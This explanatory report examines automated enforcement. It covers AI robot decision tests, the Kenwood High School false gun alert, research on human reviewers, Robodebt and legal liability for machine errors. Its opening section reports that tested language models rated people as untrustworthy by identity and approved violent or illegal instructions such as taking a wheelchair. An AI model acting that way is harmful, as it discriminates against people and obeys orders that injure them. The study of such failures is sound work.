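Azeem and colleagues tested several highly rated language models, without a physical robot, on decisions that a robot might have to make. They gave each model a sentence to complete and a list of allowed answers, then calculated how likely the model was to pick each one. In one test, the model had the role of a security patrol officer who rates people as low, medium or high risk. If a model gave "low" a probability of 20%, "medium" 50% and "high" 30%, a robot running on it would choose "medium".

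The researchers then changed only the description of the person, using dozens of terms for gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age. In other tests, they asked the model how far to trust someone, how close to stand, which facial expression to show and whom to rescue first. In some, the model had to choose between two people, such as when deciding whom a hotel robot should help. The researchers averaged the results over both orders of the names, so that a model wouldn't seem biased just because it tended to pick whoever came first.

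All the models failed. For example, they labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "european" or "able-bodied". The researchers call this direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a personal characteristic.

In a second set of tests, people could give the robot instructions in their own words. The models approved dangerous, violent and illegal instructions, including taking away someone's mobility aid. A security robot that follows plain-language instructions would need to refuse a manager's order to take a trespasser's wheelchair. The researchers argue that a robot that fails a safety test like this shouldn't be used until its makers have found and dealt with the cause.

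The tests don't show how often a working robot would discriminate. The prompts named a characteristic and asked for a risk rating without describing anything the person had done, whereas a good security system would rate behaviour and ignore identity. The tested models also date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may do better, but a company that puts one in a robot would have to repeat the tests to find out.

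The language model in Hangzhou's robots answers tourists' questions, and there is no sign that it decides which riders to warn. Limiting a model's job this way removes much of the risk. Azeem and colleagues suggest that makers who can't prove a general-purpose model safe might be able to approve a robot for a particular setting and set of tasks.

The risk is greater where a model composes warnings from a camera's picture, as Verkada's does. A picture that lets the model mention someone's red hoodie may also show their skin colour, headscarf or wheelchair. The company could test for bias fairly easily by preparing pairs of pictures that differ only in one such detail, running each pair many times, and checking whether one person got harsher warnings or a faster call to the police.

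## Does human review stop wrongful enforcement?

Public agencies often answer worries about false alarms by promising that a person will check the software's output before anyone acts on it. In October 2025, safety staff at a Maryland school district checked an alarm within two minutes and correctly cancelled it, but armed police still handcuffed a 16-year-old who had been holding a bag of crisps.

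### The alert at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County Public Schools uses Omnilert, a program that searches security-camera images for objects that look like guns. According to the district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in its safety department review every alert. They notify the police if they validate the alert, and nobody should take further action if they cancel it. Principals and some other staff also get the alerts, but only for their information.

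On the evening of 20 October, Taki Allen and three friends were outside Kenwood High School, waiting for a lift home from football practice. The district later published a timeline of what happened next.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7.05–7.06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police officer who works with schools review the alert and cancel it |
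| 7.17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's resource officer, who calls the local police precinct because school hours are over |
| 7.23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The four students sued in November 2026. According to International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, their complaint describes at least six police cars, many officers with guns drawn, and all four boys handcuffed and searched. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that police detained all four but searched only one. Nobody had a gun. The court hasn't ruled on the allegations.

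Omnilert's staff had seen the image before the district did. The company told CBS News in 2025 that the image closely resembled a gun and that it verified and forwarded the alert within seconds. The district's reviewers looked at the same image and disagreed. They had more time, but they also had to decide whether to send police, whereas Omnilert aims to forward anything that could be a gun.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the incident, and The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation, reported the findings. The alert went to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The investigators thought zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the text that cancelled the alert. The principal told them she noticed the cancellation only after the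 police had cleared the school grounds.

The safety staff's decision ended the alert inside Omnilert, but the picture stayed on people's phones, and the principal could reach the police without going through the safety department. The resource officer and the precinct could each have asked whether the safety department had already checked the alert. According to the lawsuit, the officers who arrived also had the picture. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports the lawsuit's claim that they didn't look at it before drawing their guns.

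Omnilert says it sent notice of the cancellation to everyone who had received the alert. If so, ten people in the police department could have known about the cancellation while their colleagues were driving to the school. The first officer arrived seventeen minutes after the cancellation, so there was time to tell the officers on their way.

### How a system can work "as designed" and still fail

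Omnilert said that "the system operated as designed", and the district's superintendent said the program had done what it was supposed to do, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. Both statements can be true if "the system" includes the people who review the software's alerts. The software flagged something that looked like a gun, and the reviewers decided it wasn't one. Omnilert said its involvement ended there.

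But the boys' safety also depended on the principal's phone, the resource officer and the precinct. Some of the trouble came from the system's design, which sent an alarming picture to people who had no role in deciding how to respond. The Inspector General recommended that the district review how many people get alerts, have everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train staff and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators in November 2025. It would also help if a cancellation replaced the picture at the original link, so that anyone who opened the message late would see the cancellation first.

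The district still used Omnilert in all its schools in November 2026, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026). By then the company was saying that a cancelled alert "must stay canceled".

Kenwood is also evidence that human review usually works. The Banner reports that the software had sent thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% required notifying the police. The students' lawyer claims there are 12 false alarms a day, which would be about 4,300 over two 180-day school years. If police had rushed to each one with guns drawn, Baltimore County would probably have had many cases like Allen's.

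The Inspector General's figure doesn't show that 99% of alerts were false, as some coverage claims, including The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*. The software could correctly detect a gun on a police officer's belt without anyone needing to call the police. Still, the figure makes the 90% confidence rating that the alert carried, according to the complaint, look very misleading. An officer who hears that the software is 90% sure will expect a gun, but might look at the picture first if told that fewer than one alert in 100 needs the police.

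Reviewers can correct only the mistakes they see. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used Omnilert, shot and killed another student. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that the software sent no alert because the gun wasn't visible to the cameras it was monitoring, so staff had nothing to review.

### Green's case against human oversight

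Many laws and policies allow governments to use software for important decisions as long as a person oversees it. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks these rules often make matters worse. His 2021 paper, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 documents, 23 of them passed or proposed laws. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment software makes a particular prediction or decision, such as when a judge considers a defendant's risk score.

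He first argues that governments face a dilemma because they want decisions to be consistent, which favours software, but also to fit individual cases, which favours people. Adding a human reviewer seems to provide both. Washington State, for example, lets agencies use facial recognition for some high-impact decisions if there is "meaningful human review".

Human review works only if the reviewer can recognise the software's mistakes, and Green concludes from the research that people mostly can't do so reliably. A rule requiring oversight then lets an agency adopt software it couldn't otherwise justify. It also gives the public a false sense of security, and the reviewer may be blamed for the software's mistakes.

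The Baltimore County case fits part of Green's argument. When councilmen questioned the software, the superintendent defended it by saying that "humans have to verify" its alerts. But the safety staff did recognise the mistake. The argument is weaker for a task like theirs, because someone who looks closely at a picture can often tell a crisp packet from a gun. A judge has no comparable way to check a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. Looking for a helmet in a photograph is closer to the school's task, while deciding whether a benefit claim looks suspicious is closer to the judge's.

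Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, which would keep human reviewers and still allow some government algorithms. An agency would have to explain in writing why the software suits the decision and give evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. It couldn't use the software until the public had reviewed and approved the explanation.

Requiring evidence in advance might have helped in Baltimore County. The district told investigators that it had trained principals before it switched Omnilert on, but it had no attendance records to prove it. It could have produced evidence by sending a test alert, cancelling it two minutes later, and asking all the recipients 15 minutes after that whether the alert was still active.

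### Experiments on human reviewers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on whether reviewers correct discriminatory software. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers and play a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. The researchers then trained software to predict how well each person had done.

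The researchers made two kinds of program. The "generic" one took account of gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" one ignored both. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned them to decide with the generic program (477), with the fair one (474) or alone (460).

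The researchers told the professionals that relying on the generic program might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how much each applicant's gender raised or lowered the grade. The professionals still followed the generic program as often as the fair one, and their oversight didn't prevent the generic program's discrimination. The fair program reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

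Automation bias is only part of the problem, because the professionals also acted on their own preferences. EU Policy Lab (2024), a Commission team, reported that they largely ignored the software's advice. Before choosing, 51% said they preferred male applicants and 60% preferred Germans, and people in each country tended to favour their compatriots. Gaudeul and colleagues found that some discriminated by following a biased program, while others overrode a fair one to suit their own preferences.

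At Kenwood, the Inspector General found no racial bias in Omnilert, which analyzes objects, not a person's race. Allen's grandfather asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. A review of the software can't answer that question, because the question is about a person's decision.

The Commission's experiment gave participants a financial reason not to correct the software. They earned more if the applicant they picked performed well, and the generic program was more accurate than the fair one (about 92% versus 85%). Both figures may be too high because the researchers didn't test the programs on a separate set of people. Reviewers whose only job was to prevent discrimination might have done better, but many real reviewers also have competing goals. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.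 They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software.

A 2025 University of Washington experiment found a stronger effect. Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job applicants with the help of a simulated AI. Without its advice, or with unbiased advice, people picked applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, people followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand made people 13% more likely to choose applicants who didn't fit the stereotype. The improvement was modest, and the hiring decisions weren't real.

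Reviewers may also accept more wrong decisions when rejecting them takes more work. In another experiment published in 2025, Jacob Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check an AI's suggestions. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more of its mistakes. If a police clerk can approve a fine with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, some wrong fines will probably go through because of the extra work.

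Oversight worked better among child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Software gives each report a risk score, but a technical fault made it show the wrong score for some families. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, even though overriding it sometimes required a supervisor's approval. The staff were making real decisions and didn't know that these would later be used to study human oversight.

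Besides the score, the staff in Allegheny County could consider what the caller had told them and look up the family's records. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, similarly concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is essential in ambiguous cases. Reviewers seem to do best when they have information the software lacks. No published experiment appears to have tested police staff who review a traffic robot's records, so their error rate is unknown.

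### Reviewing 1,500 warnings a day

By SUPCON's August count, its 15 Hangzhou robots had issued 170,000 warnings in about 112 days, or roughly 1,500 a day. At 30 seconds per warning, reviewing them all would take between 12 and 13 hours a day.

Two people can manage that amount of work, but it grows with the number of robots. The table extends the calculation to the 50 or so robots SUPCON had in August and the 200 or so it expected by the end of the year. It assumes each robot gives as many warnings as each of those in Hangzhou, and each reviewer works through files for six hours a day.

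| Robots | Warnings a day | Hours of review a day, at 30 seconds each | Reviewers on duty each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1,500 | 13 | 2 |
| 50 | 5,100 | 42 | 7 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 169 | 28 |

Nobody could review a warning before the robot gives it, because the rider would be gone by then. Staff need to check only the records that could lead to a penalty, which should be far fewer. But 30 seconds is enough to look at a photograph, not to find footage from another camera. At three minutes each, checking all the warnings from 15 robots would take about 13 reviewers a total of 76 hours a day.

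Even a reviewer with enough time may stop paying attention. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each file would check 720 in six hours. If 1% were wrong, about seven riders would depend on the reviewer noticing an error among hundreds of correct files. More accurate software can therefore make the remaining mistakes harder to catch. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners check. The police could mix in files they know are wrong and count how many the reviewers reject.

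Frequent false alarms can teach people the opposite habit, to take alerts less seriously. Baltimore's city schools, which are run separately from the county's, use Evolv scanners in 27 high schools. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that 14,000 people pass through them each morning and about 30% trigger an alert. That is 4,200 alerts each morning, or about 156 per school, nearly all for things like laptops and drinks. The scanners detected no weapons in the 2024–25 school year and only one BB gun in the first part of the next. After so many false alarms, a guard might search the next bag less carefully.

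Workload can't explain what happened at Kenwood. If the lawyer's figure of 12 false alarms a day is right, and each takes two minutes to review, the safety staff would spend only 24 minutes a day on them.

### What a reviewer needs

A useful review uses information that doesn't come from the software being checked, such as a second camera's view of a rider's helmet. The reviewer should also know how often the software is wrong. A reviewer who sees only a cropped picture and the word "violation" can do little more than accept the software's result.

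The reviewer also needs time to use that information before the system acts. Verkada's talking cameras can go from a first message to an alarm in 57 seconds. A guard watching 20 sites might not have opened the right video by then, even though the company could accurately say that a person can step in.

A reviewer's correct decision prevents wrongful enforcement only if it also stops the consequence. The safety staff in Baltimore County could cancel an alert, but the cancellation didn't bind the police. According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the Inspector General warned that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved. The staff who receive the Hangzhou robots' records seem to have more power, because nothing happens to a rider unless they act.

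Reviewers also need a reason to disagree with the software, and a gun alert gives them a strong reason to be cautious. Students may die if a principal ignores a real gun, but she can expect people to understand if she passes on a false alarm. According to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, the principal at Kenwood wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon. If that report is right, she passed on the alert despite having doubts about it, and training on automation bias would have made little difference. Agencies could help by recording the harm that false alarms do and by making it as easy to reject an alert as to approve it.

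Finally, a cancellation has to reach everyone who could still act on the alert. At Kenwood, anyone who missed one text message still thought the alert was active. It would be safer if police didn't respond to a camera alert until the safety department confirmed it, because officers who missed a message would then stay where they were.

Waiting for confirmation delays the response if the gun is real. The attacker in Nashville fired ten shots in 17 seconds, so even the two minutes that the safety staff took at Kenwood would have been too long. But the first officer at Kenwood arrived six minutes after the principal's report, which would also have been too late. A short wait matters more in a longer attack. The district could exempt anyone who has seen a gun or heard shots from waiting, since that person isn't relying on the software.

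### Checking before or appealing afterwards

Agencies can also correct mistakes after a penalty, when someone appeals. Gaudeul and colleagues distinguish this from reviewing the software's suggestions before anyone acts on them. An appeal often adds evidence that the earlier review lacks, from someone with a strong reason to challenge the software. A rider accused of not wearing a helmet knows whether he wore one, and may have a witness or a photograph. Staff can also spend longer on each case because they only see disputed ones.

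Many people don't appeal wrongful fines, perhaps because they don't understand the notice or decide that a small fine isn't worth an afternoon of paperwork. In a hypothetical case, the police issue 1,000 fines and 100 of them are wrong. If reviewers catch half of the mistakes before the fines go out, 50 innocent people avoid a fine. If there is no earlier review, and 20 of the 100 appeal and 16 succeed, 84 innocent people still have to pay. The police could then announce that only 1.6% of fines had been overturned, although 10% were wrong. A low rate of successful appeals is weak evidence of accuracy wherever few people appeal.

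The timing of human review should depend mainly on whether the agency can undo the harm. It can refund a fine, and the harm is smaller still if nobody has to pay until the appeal is over. But no later review can undo being made to kneel at gunpoint, so a person has to check a gun alert before anyone acts on it.

For fines, the police should use both. They should also record why appeals succeed, because the same mistake has probably affected people who didn't complain. If 30 riders win their appeals because the software mistook their dark helmets for hair, the police should search their other records for dark helmets and refund those riders too.

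## Who answers when the machine is wrong?

The Australian government lost many appeals over Robodebt, a scheme that used software to claim back welfare payments, but kept using the scheme's calculation until November 2019. By then it had unlawfully claimed money from about 433,000 people.

Robodebt used simple data matching, not AI. The software compared two sets of government records and did some division. It is a good case for asking who is to blame, because nobody could say the machine was too complicated to understand.

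### How division created debts

Australian benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services took each person's income from tax records, which often covered a whole year, and divided it evenly among the fortnights. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains that the software then compared this average with the income the person had reported when claiming benefits.

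Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13. She reports everything correctly. Averaging assigns her $1,000 in all 26 fortnights. Suppose also that the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. (The real rules were more complicated.)

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
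|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit the averaged earnings would allow | Not claimed | $150 |
| False overpayment | $0 | $450 |

She owes nothing, but the software calculates a debt of $5,850 over 13 fortnights. The figure for her yearly income is correct to the dollar, so better tax data wouldn't have helped.

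Averaging also doesn't distinguish her from a cheat. A man who secretly earned $2,000 in each of his 13 fortnights on benefit, and nothing in the rest of the year, would have the same yearly income as her. The software would give him the same $5,850 debt, although he would owe $7,800.

Income averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, whose author wrote an expert report for the official inquiry, points out that many people on benefits don't. Students are especially likely to get a wrong result because the tax year and the academic year don't match.

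If the two incomes didn't match, the department asked the person to explain why. Anyone who couldn't provide enough information got a debt. The department could then take the money from future benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. Robodebt therefore included compulsion, the last step of the enforcement chain, which the police handle in the case of the Hangzhou robots. People also had to prove they didn't owe the money, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year.

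### What Robodebt cost

The government claimed at least $1.763 billion, an average of roughly $4,100 per person. It recovered about $751 million from 381,000 people, an average of roughly $2,000 each. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, also refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts.

The government eventually admitted that debts based only on averaging had no proper legal basis. It promised to refund the money, and in 2021 it settled a class action for a further $112 million. Justice Murphy, who approved the settlement, thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they had known the scheme was unlawful.

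A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, began work in August 2022. It published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned that averaging might not comply with the law. In February 2015, the minister, Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister, signed a document that said the scheme would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet said no legislation was required and didn't mention averaging. The scheme was part of a package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years.

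The Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had changed. It also concluded that it was apparent by early 2017, almost three years before the scheme ended, that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the Commission's 2023 report, which described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

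The new documents let the claimants' lawyers reopen the case. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. Most eligible people can choose between a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, depending on their category, and an individual assessment that could bring them more. According to *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects the fixed payments to go out by March 2027 and the individual ones to begin in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

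The two settlements will cost the government up to $660.5 million on top of the refunds. Taxpayers will pay for them, so the settlements don't by themselves hold any official to account.

### What happened to the officials

The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of government employees, reported in September 2024 that 12 of the 16 people it examined had together broken the code of conduct 97 times.

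Two had run the Department of Human Services. Kathryn Campbell didn't make sure anyone sought legal advice in 2017, and she restarted averaging that August when she knew, or should have known, that the debts might be wrong. In 2019 her successor, Renée Leon, misrepresented the department's legal position to the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. The commission couldn't punish either of them because they had left the public service. They only have to disclose the findings if they seek work in the public service again within five years and are asked. The commission recommended reprimands, fines and demotions for four people still in the public service.

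The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals* reports that the Anti-Corruption Commission initially decided not to investigate because it thought it probably wouldn't find significant new evidence. It reversed that decision after an outside inspector criticised how it had handled a conflict of interest, and started work in April 2025.

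In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026), Mark Withnell intentionally misled Department of Social Services officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corruption.

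Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted as a result of the investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that key admissions from the investigation can't be used in a criminal court and that the remaining evidence wasn't strong enough. No official appears to have been charged with a crime over Robodebt.

Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, said the NACC investigation had cleared him of misleading Cabinet. But the two inquiries had different tasks. The Royal Commission criticised him for not asking an obvious question, and a minister can fail to ask one without being corrupt.

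### Michigan's fraud software

The US state of Michigan had a similar failure in its unemployment insurance. Between 2013 and 2015, a system known as MiDAS accused about 40,000 people of fraud, often without staff looking at the case. It sometimes spread people's earnings evenly over several weeks, as Robodebt did, and the state could demand a penalty of four times the alleged overpayment. The state's unemployment agency later reviewed about 22,000 cases that the software had decided alone and found no fraud in 93% of them. It also found no fraud in about 44% of cases in which staff had some part. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how many errors they caught, but they clearly missed many. Michigan's supreme court ruled in 2022 that people could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

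### Was there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004. Manufacturers normally answer for faults in their products. But if a machine learns to do something its maker couldn't have foreseen, Matthias argued, nobody has enough control over it to be fairly blamed. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes the resulting choice between banning such machines and accepting that no one is responsible for what they do.

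In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons that choose their own targets. Suppose one kills soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have told the army that it would sometimes make mistakes, and the commander who sent it out didn't pick the target. Punishing the weapon would achieve nothing because it can't suffer. He concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons, because somebody has to be able to answer for deaths in war.

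Neither argument fits Robodebt. The software did what officials had specified, and government lawyers had seen the problem before the scheme began. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that people usually hold the operator responsible when a machine works as specified, and sometimes blame the manufacturer when it doesn't. By that standard, the government is responsible for Robodebt.

It is harder to say which people in the government were to blame. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, a term the American scholar Dennis Thompson introduced in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision, it can be difficult to find anyone responsible for the result. In Robodebt, one department designed the scheme, another knew about the legal problem, a minister took the proposal to Cabinet, and other ministers approved it. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reports that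 the conduct inquiry found a chain of individual failures, with no one person wholly to blame.

But each person can still be responsible for their own part in a shared failure. Investigators eventually found particular people who had misled colleagues, ignored complaints or failed to get legal advice. The evidence in court in 2021 had suggested a blunder, but documents that came out later showed that people had known much more. The apparent responsibility gap was partly a lack of evidence, and getting that evidence took a public inquiry with unusual powers.

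The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish worries that people will blame someone too quickly. A car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. In what she calls a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. In 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She may well have deserved some blame, but she hadn't designed the car or decided to test it with one driver instead of two.

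The principal at Kenwood High School was in a similar position, because she missed a cancellation on an alert she didn't need to receive. Robodebt was mostly the opposite, because the conduct commission criticised senior officials and found that front-line staff had properly raised concerns but been ignored. Welfare recipients bore the consequences of the machine's errors, since they had to find old payslips or pay. Applying Elish's idea to them is a stretch because they weren't operating anything, but they were the people closest to the machine and had the least control over it.

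### Philosophers who doubt the gap

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new technology. People can demand an explanation, ask for an apology or insist on a repair without first proving that somebody controlled every step. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also argues that autonomous AI doesn't create a gap.

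Robodebt partly supports Tigard. The head of the public service commission apologised, the department withdrew the debts and refunded the money, and the government paid compensation, although no one person had designed the scheme. But an apology from a commissioner who took no part in the scheme doesn't settle who deserved blame, and the question of blame matters to someone who spent years under a false accusation.

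John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some are welcome. People sometimes face choices in which every option does serious wrong, and passing the choice to a machine could spare them some of the burden. This might apply to a hospital with too few ventilators. His argument is a poor defence of Robodebt, because the government had an obvious better option, asking for people's actual earnings before claiming they owed anything.

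Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think the argument treats several problems as one. In a 2021 paper they distinguish four responsibility gaps, which can occur independently. The table applies them to Robodebt.

| Gap | What is missing | In Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who fairly deserves blame | Small, since investigators found misconduct by named people |
| Moral accountability | Someone who understands the system well enough to explain it to the people it affects | Avoidable, since the calculation fits in a few sentences |
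| Public accountability | Officials who answer to parliament, courts or the public for the system | Large until the Royal Commission, since officials misled the Ombudsman and the Cabinet proposal left out averaging |
| Active responsibility | People who know it is their job to prevent harm and can do it | Large, since junior staff objected and their seniors took little notice |

Separating these gaps is more useful than asking whether there is one gap. Punishing Withnell would reduce the culpability gap but wouldn't help the next junior employee who notices a mistake. To help that employee, someone would need the power to stop the system and a duty to respond when staff report a problem.

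In 2018, Santoni de Sio and another philosopher, Jeroen van den Hoven, proposed preventing responsibility gaps through what they call meaningful human control, which has two conditions. The system has to respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, including moral reasons. What the system does must also be traceable to at least one person who understands it and accepts responsibility for its effects. A system can meet both conditions without a person approving each decision.

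Robodebt failed the first condition. The law required officials to consider what people had actually earned in each fortnight, but the software didn't account for this. It did respond to the government's wish to save money, so the condition only helps if the people in charge are pursuing the right things. Whether Robodebt met the second condition is less clear. Officials understood averaging, but hardly anyone accepted responsibility for its effects while the scheme was running.

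### What learning systems add

Anyone with the tax record and a calculator could check a Robodebt, but it is harder to find out why a program trained on thousands of pictures mistook a particular dark helmet for hair. The error comes from millions of numbers that the software adjusted during training, not from a rule that a programmer wrote, and the makers might not discover it until the robot is on the street.

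Responsibility can also be spread among more organisations. A police robot might use a language model from one company, vision software from another and a body from a third. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that it is hard to blame any one user, developer or deployer because none of them fully controls an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself.

But the law doesn't usually require complete control. An employer can't control everything a lorry driver does, yet still has to pay if the driver injures someone while working. Beach relied on the same principle when he explained why the Australian government would have been liable for its officials.

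Makers can also foresee that a machine will make errors without being able to foresee each one. If tests show that a robot wrongly flags 5% of riders who are wearing helmets, the police know it will flag some riders wrongly, even though they can't know which ones. If they fine people without any further check, they have chosen to accept those errors and can't call a wrong fine an unforeseeable accident.

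That leaves fewer cases in which Matthias's argument might apply. A company might test a robot carefully, publish its weaknesses and monitor it in use, and the robot might still do something harmful that no reasonable test would have revealed. Blaming an engineer for that would be unfair, but somebody could still pay for the harm. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) distinguishes legal from moral responsibility and notes that legal responsibility often depends on an agreement about how to settle a problem. A society can decide in advance that the company pays, much as it makes drivers insure their cars, without deciding that anyone is guilty.

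Systems that keep learning make the evidence harder to preserve. If a robot keeps training on data from its junction, as Longgang's reportedly can, the software may no longer make the same mistake by the time a rider appeals. An agency would need to keep the picture and the exact version of the software behind each penalty, or nobody could find out what went wrong.

Ordinary people may not share the philosophers' worry that responsibility disappears. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites research by Noh showing that they divide responsibility among the people and machines involved. These judgements aren't necessarily fair, because spreading the blame widely could let the main culprit off lightly.

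### Air Canada's chatbot

Companies have already tried to avoid liability by blaming their software. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a normal ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. According to another page on the site, the airline didn't give the discount after the trip, and Air Canada refused to pay.

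Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was less reliable than another. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. It awarded him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

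The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the amount was tiny, but its reasoning deals easily with the simplest form of the responsibility gap. Air Canada was liable because it had let the chatbot answer customers without taking enough care over what the chatbot told them. The tribunal didn't need to know why the answer was wrong, or whether anyone at the airline could have predicted it.

The same reasoning may not help someone harmed by a government system. In the first Robodebt settlement, Justice Murphy doubted that the Australian government owed welfare recipients a legal duty of care, and considered their negligence claims weak. The recipients had good prospects of getting their money back, but further damages were much less certain.

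The second settlement added a claim for misfeasance in public office, which is much harder to prove than negligence. An official must have known that an act was unlawful, or have been recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and have had a similar attitude to the harm. Beach thought it would have been easy to hold the government liable if the claimants had proved this against its officials. An airline can therefore be liable for a careless chatbot, while a government that carelessly sends out false debts may owe little beyond a refund. (These cases come from two countries and involve different kinds of claims, so the contrast may be less sharp elsewhere.)

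### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue the makers of software. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that go on sale or into use after that date. It replaces a 1985 directive that didn't make clear whether software counted as a product.

The new directive explicitly covers software, whether it runs inside a robot or on a remote server. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If a security robot ran over a child's foot because its software failed to detect her, her family wouldn't have to identify the engineer who made the mistake.

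Several of the changes deal with problems that AI makes worse:

- Makers can be liable for defects that arise after the sale if they still control the product, for example through updates.
- Courts have to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.
- A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.
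- If a case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or its connection to the damage, as long as the claimant shows that it is likely.

The directive is much less useful to someone who gets a wrong fine. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, and discrimination or a breach of privacy isn't enough by itself. A rider who pays a €100 fine because software mistook her helmet for hair couldn't use the directive to get her money back. If a false accusation caused a medically recognised depressive illness, she might have a claim, but she would have to show that the software was defective. Software that correctly applies an unlawful rule, as Robodebt's did, might not count as defective.

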